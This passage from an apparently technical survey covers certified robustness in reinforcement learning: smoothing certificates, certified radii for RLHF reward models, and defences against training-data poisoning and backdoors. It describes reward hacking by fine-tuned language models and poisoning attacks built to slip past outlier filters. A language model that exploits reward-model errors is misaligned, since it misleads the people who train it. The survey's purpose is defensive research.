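The ℓ₁ extension adds little. A perturbation's ℓ₂ norm never exceeds its ℓ₁ norm, so the original ℓ₂ certificate for a budget B already covers every ℓ₁ attack of size B. Apart from sampling error, the original certificate is also at least as tight as the new total-variation bound.

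The action certificate covers a new kind of attack, but it requires the agent to take bad actions deliberately. Suppose an agent with two actions does the opposite of what it chose 10 per cent of the time, and the attacker can reverse the choice before this random step. One reversal can make an outcome at most nine times as likely, so a failure rate of 1 per cent can rise to 9 per cent. Two reversals can raise it to 81 per cent. The certificate therefore becomes weak after very few changed actions unless the agent acts much more randomly, which lowers its reward when there is no attack.

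In tests with ℓ₂ attacks on Cartpole and Freeway, the new bounds were tighter than the original ones at larger budgets, particularly on Freeway. The difference shrank as σ grew. Mu and colleagues suggest this is because returns vary more at high noise, which makes the estimates less accurate.

Any improvement is surprising, because the original bound is already the best possible for a given distribution of returns. A valid method could beat it only by handling sampling error better or by using finer reward thresholds. The improvement could also come from a flaw in the printed algorithm, which imposes a constraint only at returns that occur in the sample, although the constraint must hold at the lowest return the environment allows. If a Cartpole agent scored 200 in every sampled episode, the optimisation would give a bound of 200 for any attack budget, before the margin for sampling error.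 Unless the code handles this differently, the original bound is the safer choice.

### Training for the certificate

The usual way to prepare an agent for smoothing is to add the same noise during training. This maximises average return under noise, but a certificate for a positive budget gives more weight to bad episodes. For example, suppose one agent always earns 15 and another earns 20 in 80 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. Training for average return would select the second agent, whose mean is 16. At B = σ, ignoring sampling error, the first agent's certified mean is still 15, while the second's falls to 8.7.

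Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, change the training so that noise is less likely to cause mistakes. They start from the single-action radius, which grows with the gap between the best two Q-values. Their method, CAMP, therefore adds a penalty

max{0, m − [Q(o, a₁) − Q(o, a₂)]},

where o is a noisy observation, a₁ and a₂ are the actions the network rates highest, and m is a target gap. The penalty disappears once a₁ leads by at least m. CAMP sets m to the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch.

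Adding this penalty directly to Q-learning makes training unstable. The easiest way to widen the gap is to inflate the best action's value, and Q-learning then copies the inflated value into the targets for earlier states. CAMP avoids this by training two networks. The reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations in the usual way, without the penalty. The primary network, which is deployed after training, learns to choose the same actions as the reference network and is trained with the penalty.

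The gap is only approximately linked to the total-reward certificate, because the theory assumes optimal Q-values. The approximation affects how well CAMP works, but the certificates are still valid because Wang and colleagues compute them afterwards by ordinary policy smoothing, with 10,000 episodes per agent.

On Cartpole, CAMP had higher certified returns than noisy training at every noise level and budget tested. The gain was largest for agents that see five frames at σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. CAMP also did clearly better on Highway, a driving simulation in which the agent sees the positions and speeds of nearby cars.

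CAMP's gains were small on the three Atari games, Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the gains were most visible for attack budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 on one-round Pong, 0.15 to 0.4 on Freeway, and 0 to 0.3 on Bank Heist. Even a budget of 0.4 is too small to turn one pixel from black to white. CAMP therefore improves the certificates for images but does not extend them to attacks that change much of the screen.

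Wang and colleagues also report that CAMP raised the smallest gap seen in 10,000 Cartpole games from zero to about 0.0002 at most. This is weak evidence that the penalty works as intended. A continuous Q-network that pushes left in some states and right in others must have a zero gap somewhere between them, so the minimum depends mainly on how close the games come to such points.

When trained and tested without noise, CAMP performed about as well as the standard method on single-frame Cartpole, Pong and Freeway, and slightly worse on five-frame Cartpole, where it scored 195.8 against 199.5. Training took about twice as long on most tasks, including Pong, where it used 27.9 GPU hours instead of 12.7. On the Atari games, CAMP's primary network trained for a million more steps than the baseline, so some of its small gain there may come from longer training.

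### Certifying a risk-averse objective

Sometimes the mean is the wrong thing to certify. A hospital or a factory may prefer a slightly lower average with fewer disasters. In September 2026 Li and colleagues extended the optimisation method to the exponential utility,

U = (1/β) log E[exp(βJ)], with β < 0.

For β close to zero, this is approximately the mean return minus |β|/2 times the variance of the return. A more negative β means stronger aversion to risk. If we divide the returns of the two agents above by 20 and set β = −1, the steady agent has a utility of 0.75 and the risky one about 0.70, although the risky agent has the higher mean.

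Li and colleagues replace J with exp(βJ) in the optimisation and convert the result back into a utility. To find the distance limit ρ, they assume that the attacker changes only the first observation. They argue that the first change affects everything afterwards, but this does not by itself rule out a better-timed attack later. Kumar and colleagues' lemma fills this gap because it also covers adaptive attacks on later observations.

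The same lemma gives a simpler certificate. The designer can lower the probability of reaching each return threshold, as in ordinary policy smoothing, and calculate the utility of the resulting distribution. At B = σ, the risky agent's chance of a high return falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and its utility falls from 0.70 to 0.32. The steady agent's utility stays at 0.75.

To test whether risk-averse training improves certificates, Li and colleagues trained agents with several values of β, then certified both their mean return and their utility. On Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, moderate risk aversion raised even the certified mean, mostly at larger budgets. The bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. CartPole showed a similar pattern.

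A third task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine, suggests why. Wear is measured from 0 to 10, and a repair costs 2, or 5 once wear has reached 9. The best policy repairs the machine when wear passes some threshold, and a risk-averse agent uses a lower threshold. Suppose the true wear is 7.5 and an attacker makes it look like 6.5. An agent with a threshold of 7 skips a repair it would otherwise have made, while one with a threshold of 5 still makes it. But if the threshold is too low, the agent wastes money on repairs even without an attack.

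A designer has to find a good β by training several agents and comparing their certificates. If six certificates each hold with 99 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence for the best one falls to 94 per cent, unless the designer corrects for the selection or certifies the chosen agent again on new episodes. The printed pseudocode also applies the exponential at every time step instead of once to the total return. If the code does the same, the reported bounds are for a different quantity.

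### Discarding impossible inputs

Gaussian noise can produce impossible observations, such as a robot position inside a wall. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding these samples and drawing again can make the usual certificate false.

The certificate limits how quickly the probability of a fixed event can change when the centre of the noise moves. After filtering, the designer instead measures a label's share of the surviving samples, which is the probability that a sample survives and gets that label divided by the probability that it survives. The denominator also changes as the centre moves. If nine in ten samples are discarded and nine tenths of the rest get a certain label, that label's share is 0.9, but the probability that a sample survives and gets the label is only 0.09.

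In the simplest counterexample, inputs are single numbers and σ = 1. The filter keeps samples below −1, labelled A, and samples above 1, labelled B. With the noise centred at −0.1, A's share of the surviving samples is 0.576, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry, the majority label changes when the centre reaches zero, a shift of only 0.1.

Khilji and colleagues give two ways to correct the radius without changing the classifier. The first uses the probability that a sample both survives and gets a given label. In the example, this probability is 0.184 for A and 0.136 for B, and half the difference between their Φ⁻¹ values is exactly 0.1. This method works for any fixed filter and needs no extra runs of the network. The second can give larger radii, but it requires a proof that the spread of the surviving samples stays below a known limit wherever the noise is centred.

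No correction is necessary if the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted inputs stays inside the set. Simple limits on each sensor reading give a convex set, but a floor plan with walls usually does not. Clipping impossible samples, or moving them to permitted values in some other way, is also safe because the same fixed rule applies wherever the noise is centred.

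Tests on images suggest that filtering is rarely worth using. On 10,000 standard test images, a published filter that keeps only confident predictions appeared to certify 60.1 per cent at a radius of 0.5. The corrected figure was 32.0 per cent, lower than the 39.2 per cent certified by smoothing without a filter. In a separate search of 128 images, Khilji and colleagues found 12 whose labels changed within the radius given by the uncorrected method.

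Their one test on sequential decisions used a simulated robot that has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For three trained controllers, the certified probability of avoiding any safety cost stayed above one half when the centres of the random proposals shifted by a total of up to 0.02. The certificate covers only changes to the proposals. To extend it to attacks on observations, a designer would need to prove a limit on how far a false observation can move a proposal. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches its goals.

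### What smoothing costs a team of robots

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, from May 2026, shows how much smoothing can reduce performance. Four robots share an 8 by 8 grid and a single policy, and each sees only the 5 by 5 area around it. Smoothing cuts the share of robots that reach their goals by roughly 30 percentage points, to the 65 per cent or so mentioned in the last section, so the study deploys its policies without smoothing.

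The study compares ordinary PPO with two kinds of robust training. The first, adversarial training, combines attacked observations with a penalty on changes in the policy. The second then adds a penalty that directly increases the certified radius, using the policy's own recent experience. A third approach, post-hoc training, teaches a new policy from states that an adversarially trained policy has visited.

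| Training | Success, no attack | Success, worst test | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, then radius penalty | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Post-hoc radius training | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The success rates are for the unsmoothed policies and the radii are for their smoothed versions, so no row describes a single agent with both properties. The policy in the last row had the largest radius and the worst performance. It reaches states that were not in the training data and may confidently choose bad actions there. Such actions can still have a large certified radius, because the radius only guarantees that the action stays the same.

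The radii are also much smaller than the attacks. Each observation has 75 numbers, and an attack that changes every number by up to 0.20 can have an ℓ₂ size of up to 1.7, about twelve times the average radius of the best policy. With σ = 0.10 and the 500 samples used per state, even a perfectly consistent policy could not have a certified radius above 0.22. Deploying the smoothed version would therefore have lowered success by 30 points without certifying protection against these attacks.

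The evidence for the unsmoothed policies' gains comes only from testing. According to the study, the 2.5 per cent figure comes from a one-step gradient attack with changes of up to 0.20. At the same limit, a ten-step attack with five restarts left PPO at 72.5 per cent, although more steps should make an attack stronger. The ten-step attack was probably badly tuned, so a better attacker might also do more damage to the robust policies.

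### Certified radii for reward models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to predict human preferences. This can lead to reward hacking, where the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of a certified radius to this problem.

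For each prompt, the language model writes several answers, and training compares each answer's score with the group average. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, so an error matters most when it puts an answer on the wrong side. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the final layer of the reward model would have to change for this to happen. If A is the answer's score minus the average, and d is the distance between the answer's internal features and the group's average features, the radius is

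Δ = |A| / d.

Training then multiplies the answer's usual update by 1 − ε/Δ. If A = 0.5 and d = 2, the radius Δ is 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the update shrinks to 60 per cent of its normal size. With ε = 0.3, the multiplier is −0.2, so training makes a small update in the opposite direction. The method sets ε from the radii in each batch, so that it always lowers the multiplier most for the least reliable answers.

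In tests on summarising posts and following instructions, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a separate, more reliable reward model. The method does not need several reward models or the data used to train the original one.

The radius guarantees only that one answer stays on the same side of the average when the final layer of the reward model changes slightly, so the method does not certify the trained language model. The true preferences may differ from the reward model by much more than that, or in the features, which the calculation treats as fixed. Because the final layer is linear, the method can find the radius with a short calculation and adds no random noise. It takes from smoothing only the use of a radius to decide which updates to trust.

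## Guarantees when the training data have been poisoned

Policy smoothing adds noise to a trained policy's observations, so it can't help if an attacker has already tampered with the training data. A defence against poisoning has to limit how much false records can influence training. The exact reward-poisoning defence did this by modelling an attacker who changes no more than necessary. For large policies, researchers usually assume only that the attacker can change a limited number of records, in any way.

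*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts changes to the training data in two ways. It counts whole trajectories when an attacker interferes during data collection, because the interference may alter everything that follows in the same episode. It counts single transitions when an attacker edits the stored dataset, because only the edited transitions change. A guarantee against r changed trajectories also covers r edited transitions, which lie in at most r trajectories. The reverse is not true, because one false trajectory of 1,000 steps can contain 1,000 false transitions.

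### Partition and vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the trajectories into u groups and trains a separate policy on each. At every step the policies vote, and the agent takes the most popular action. A hash function assigns each trajectory to a group. For Atari games, it adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after dividing by u. Because the result depends only on that trajectory, adding or deleting one affects only one group. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since the replacement may land in a different group.

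K changes can therefore corrupt at most K policies. Each corrupted policy can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If 35 of 50 policies vote for left and 15 for right, and ties go to left, no set of 10 changes can alter the action. The proof requires only that the learning algorithm be repeatable, so the designer has to fix its random seeds.

The guarantee is weakest in states where the policies disagree. One variant strengthens it there by adding up the votes over the last W states. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split three to three in the current state, so one change to the training data can alter the action. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for the leading action and 6 for the other, and the action stays the same under any two changes. Another variant picks the window with the largest average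 lead. It tolerates only one change in this example, because the attacker can also influence which window it picks.

Adding up votes over time makes sense only if the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. This is true in Freeway, where the agent mostly walks forward, but not in Breakout or Highway. The table gives results for 50 policies trained with DQN. In the last two columns, each cell lists the return without poisoning, then the average number of changes an action tolerates.

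| Environment | Return of one ordinary policy | Vote on the current state | Vote over four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 / 16.8 | 11.7 / 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 / 2.1 | 15.0 / 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 / 7.2 | 13.4 / 6.3 |

The ordinary policy's return on Breakout varied enormously between runs, so the cost of voting there is uncertain.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies tolerates at most 25 changes, however large the dataset is. Wu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories, so 25 changes amount to about 0.02 per cent of the trajectories. To tolerate 7 per cent, the designer would need to split the dataset into about 17,000 groups, and each group would have only about seven trajectories, too few for a policy to learn much from.

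### From votes to a bound on reward

To bound the total reward, Wu and colleagues adapt the trajectory search from *CROP*. For each state, they work out which actions could win the vote after K changes. Suppose three actions have 30, 12 and 8 votes. Ignoring how ties are broken, nine corrupted policies can bring the second action level with the first at 21 votes each, but it takes eleven to bring the third level with the first.

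This bound is conservative because the search allows the attacker to corrupt a different set of K policies at every step, whereas a real attacker has to choose its changes once, before training.

Like the search in *CROP*, this search requires a finite set of actions and a deterministic environment, although the certificates for single actions don't need determinism. The tree of possible trajectories also grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, by which point the voting policies had earned only 4 and 2 points even without poisoning.

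### Randomised training

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by making training random. At each update, the algorithm picks a random batch of records, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise before changing the network's parameters. The limit restricts how much one record can change the parameters, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. A second version protects whole trajectories by applying the limit to the combined update from each trajectory.

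Training of this kind satisfies differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data. Let D be the clean dataset and D̃ any dataset that differs from it by at most r changes. For every set S of possible trained policies,

P(training on D gives a policy in S) ≤ e^ε P(training on D̃ gives a policy in S) + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean that the changes hardly affect the outcome. Both values grow with r.

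The bound on return follows in two steps. Suppose returns lie between 0 and b, and let G be the average return, over many episodes, of the policy that training happens to produce. First take S to be all policies with G above some threshold t:

P(G > t, clean data) ≤ e^ε P(G > t, poisoned data) + δ.

As in policy smoothing, the area under the curve of P(G > t) gives the mean. Write J for the mean on clean data and J̃ for the mean on poisoned data. Integrating both sides gives J ≤ e^ε J̃ + bδ, and therefore

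J̃ ≥ e^(−ε) (J − bδ).

If b = 100, J = 80, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.607 × (80 − 0.1), or about 48.5. Doubling the number of changes roughly doubles ε, and at ε = 1 the bound falls to 29.4 even if δ stays the same. The bound guarantees half the clean return only if ε is at most about 0.69.

The same privacy condition also limits the shortfall b − G, which gives a second valid bound:

J̃ ≥ b − e^ε (b − J) − bδ.

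In the example this is 66.9, much better than 48.5. It is the stronger of the two when ε is below about 1.4, so a designer whose policy is close to the maximum return should compute both. Liu and colleagues use only the first form, together with a version based on Rényi differential privacy, which bounds the privacy lost over many training steps more tightly.

Like policy smoothing, the method covers random environments, continuous actions and episodes of any length. Its guarantee holds for any attack that makes at most r changes.

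### How much poisoning the certificates cover

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, Breakout and HalfCheetah, with 2 million transitions for each. They trained 50 policies per setting and ran each for 10 episodes to estimate J. Their headline result is that performance falls by no more than half with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. Both figures are for Freeway and count whole trajectories. The underlying numbers, calculated from the reported percentages and dataset sizes, are much closer together:

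| Game | COPA | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 10 of 121,892 (0.008%) | 70 of 976 (7.17%) |
| Breakout | 16 of 209,049 (0.0075%) | 75 of 3,648 (2.05%) |

Counted in trajectories, the improvement is about sevenfold on Freeway and fivefold on Breakout, not several hundredfold. COPA's figures also come from the shortened episodes. Liu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as one change, but the standard privacy analysis of this training method covers additions and removals, so a replacement would count as two. If their calculation follows that analysis, 70 changes cover 35 replaced trajectories.

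The method tolerates roughly ten times as many changes when the edits are to single transitions. On Freeway that would be about 700 out of 2 million, or 0.035 per cent. The 7 per cent figure therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who edits transitions scattered across the stored dataset.

Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods' certificates for single actions, using the same data and setting the noise so that the returns were similar. With DQN on Freeway, an action tolerated 58.7 changed trajectories on average under randomised training and 10.1 under COPA. On Breakout, the averages were 7.6 and 6.6. Reducing the noise on Breakout raised the return from 321 to 367 but lowered the average for randomised training to 3.2, below COPA's.

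More noise generally gives better certificates but worse policies. Between no noise and the highest level tested, DQN's return fell from 20.1 to 16.0 on Freeway and from 385 to 268 on Breakout. The return of C51, which learns the whole distribution of returns, fell from 389 to 103 on Breakout.

On HalfCheetah, the policies scored 96.5 with ordinary training and 87.0 with medium noise. Liu and colleagues then attacked the training data at that noise level by replacing rewards with random numbers or reversing their signs.

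| Trajectories poisoned | Certified score | Score with random rewards | Score with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

Here the certificate still guarantees just over half the ordinary score when 10 per cent of trajectories are poisoned. Both attacks follow simple fixed rules and change only rewards, so a stronger attack could lower the scores closer to the guaranteed minimum.

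### Which policy the certificate is about

J̃ is an average over all the policies that training might produce. If four training runs in five produce a policy with a return of 100 and the fifth produces one with a return of 0, the average is 80, but a designer who trains once may get the policy that returns 0. Variation between policies also makes the estimate of the average less certain. Liu and colleagues use the DKW inequality, which assumes independent episodes and, with 500 of them, gives a margin of about 9 per cent of the range of returns. But ten episodes from the same policy are not independent samples of the training process. If most of the variation is between policies, the effective sample size is closer to 50, and the margin is about 28 per cent.

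A designer who can run the finished policy for hundreds of clean episodes can measure its return directly, whether or not the training data were poisoned. The certificate is more useful for planning. If the dataset is trusted, it bounds how much a later attack on the data could reduce the return. If the data may already be poisoned, the same inequalities bound how much better the policy could have been with clean data. With the earlier values of b, ε and δ, a training process that averages a return of 80 on the suspect data could have averaged at most 87.9 on clean data.

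A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through the training data, that makes the policy misbehave when a particular signal appears. Direct measurement can miss it because normal test episodes don't contain the signal. COPA's vote count helps because the agent can check it in any state it reaches. If the chosen action leads by 20 votes, 10 changes to the dataset can't be responsible for that choice, even if the signal is present.

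### What statistics says about corrupted data

Other theoretical work studies how close to optimal any learner can get when some of its data are false. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that developed ATLA, let the attacker replace a share c of all transitions. They prove that in a linear MDP with d features and H steps, the attacker can leave any learner with a gap of order dHc below the optimal return, even by changing only the rewards. More data doesn't close this gap.

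The attacker achieves this by concentrating on whatever the data cover least. In a table with 100 states and four actions, a dataset spread evenly over the 400 state-action pairs gives each pair 0.25 per cent of the data. An attacker who can change c = 0.1 per cent of the dataset can falsify 40 per cent of the records for one pair, which shifts its average reward by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner can't distinguish an average inflated in this way from a truly high one. At c = 0.25 per cent, the attacker can falsify every record for the pair. In many ordinary estimation problems, by contrast, the damage from a given share of false data doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Because the damage here depends on d, models in which only a few features matter are attractive, and *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) extends the theory in that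 direction.

If the data cover every direction in feature space, Zhang and colleagues can nearly match this limit, apart from extra factors of H, by replacing ordinary least squares with a regression method that resists false records. The learner needs to know c only when coverage is poorer. Suppose a dataset has 990 records of one action, with an average reward of 0.5, and 10 records of another, all with a reward of 1. The second action is better if the data are clean, but may be worth nothing if an attacker changed 1 per cent of the records. A learner that does well on large clean datasets has to choose the second action in such cases, and loses 0.5 if the records are false. An agent that could still interact with the environment could check by trying the second action a few more times.

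Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, measure corruption by size instead of by count. Their ζ adds up how far the attacker shifts the expected Bellman target at each step of each episode, so one large shift can count the same as many small ones. They then reduce the weight of records that have little support from the rest of the data. In the linear case, record i has weight 1/σᵢ², where

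σᵢ² = max{1, √(φᵢᵀ Λ⁻¹ φᵢ) / α}, with Λ = λI + Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ / σⱼ².

The square root measures uncertainty the same way the exploration bonus for linear MDPs does. Because the weights also appear in Λ, the algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and recalculates them until they converge.

In a table with α = 0.1 and λ = 1, each record gets full weight if its state-action pair has at least 99 records. If the pair has only four, each gets a weight of about 0.12. The average reward for that pair stays the same, because all its records have equal weight. But the learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value, and the lower weights nearly double this penalty, so the policy avoids the pair unless its apparent advantage is large. When records share features, the weights also stop a few unusual records from distorting estimates for other pairs.

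For a linear MDP with n episodes, well-spread data and total rewards of at most 1, the resulting gap is of order

H d^(3/2) / √n + dζ/n.

The first term is the usual error from limited data. The second depends on the average corruption per episode, ζ/n, and no method can improve its order. If the total corruption ζ grows more slowly than the number of episodes n, the gap tends to zero. If the average stays at 0.001 and d is 100, a gap of about 0.1 remains, ignoring constants, however much data the learner has.

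The theory requires ζ to set α, but Ye and colleagues tune α in their experiments instead. Their practical version trains ten Q-networks and gives less weight to records on which the networks disagree. They tested it on three simulated robots, with random or adversarial changes to either rewards or dynamics. It beat the same algorithm without weights in all twelve tests, with an average return of 2,213 against 1,084. However, it scored 1,017 on HalfCheetah with adversarial rewards, compared with 7,300 with random ones. The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks used in these tests.

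### Why a gap to the optimum is not a certificate

These theorems bound J(π*) − J(π), where π* is the optimal policy and π is the learned one. The designer doesn't know J(π*), so even if the gap is only 0.1, they can't tell whether the learned policy earns 0.8 or 0.2. Liu and colleagues make this objection to the whole line of work. Zhang and colleagues partly answer it, because their theorem for incomplete coverage compares the learned policy with any policy that the data cover. If the data cover an existing controller whose return the designer has measured, subtracting the theorem's bound from that return gives a lower bound on the learned policy's return.

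Calculating the bound requires explicit constants, the true quality of the coverage and an upper limit on the corruption, and the designer normally has none of these. The bound can also be too large to be useful. With ten features, ten steps, ideal coverage, noiseless rewards and 1 per cent of the data corrupted, the corruption term in Zhang and colleagues' bound is about 130 before constants, while the highest possible return is 10. The theory is more useful for choosing an algorithm and deciding which data to collect than for certifying a particular policy.

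### Attacks that do not look like outliers

A simpler defence is to delete suspicious records before training, but it works only if false records look unusual. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the damage from an attack depends on how the changes are spread over the dataset as well as on their total size. Most earlier attacks set the same limit for every record, whereas theirs limits the total change across the dataset and makes larger changes to records with more influence on learning. In tests on the simulated robot Walker2d, this lowered the returns of four offline algorithms by 14 to 85 per cent and usually did more damage than equal limits.

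An outlier filter measures how unusual a record looks, not how much it affects the policy, so an attacker can make modest changes where they affect the policy most. A stricter filter would catch more of these changes, but it would also delete genuine rare events, such as a near-collision, that the agent needs to learn from. Qiu and colleagues say their changes also evade existing detectors, but they report no detection results, so the evidence so far covers only the damage. They recommend building robustness into the value estimates instead of relying on filters.

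The certificates in this section don't depend on detecting false records, but an attacker can get around a limit on how many there are. Both COPA and randomised training count a tiny edit as a full change, so an attacker who adds a small error to every transition exceeds any realistic r, and the guarantee no longer applies. Ye and colleagues' ζ handles this attack better because it measures the total size of the changes, but it gives only a bound on the suboptimality gap.

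### What is lost without a model of the attacker

In the seven-action example, the exact reward-poisoning defence guaranteed 7.33 out of a possible 10 even though the attacker had changed the rewards of three actions. If each action had the same number of records, the attacker would have changed 43 per cent of the records, far more than the certificates above tolerate on Freeway or Breakout.

A defender who assumes only that the number of changes is limited can no longer infer which rewards are genuine. COPA and randomised training can limit the harm from a few false records, but they can't recover the original records. In exchange, the defender is protected even if it misjudges the attacker's goals and methods, and the protection covers false states and transitions as well as false rewards.
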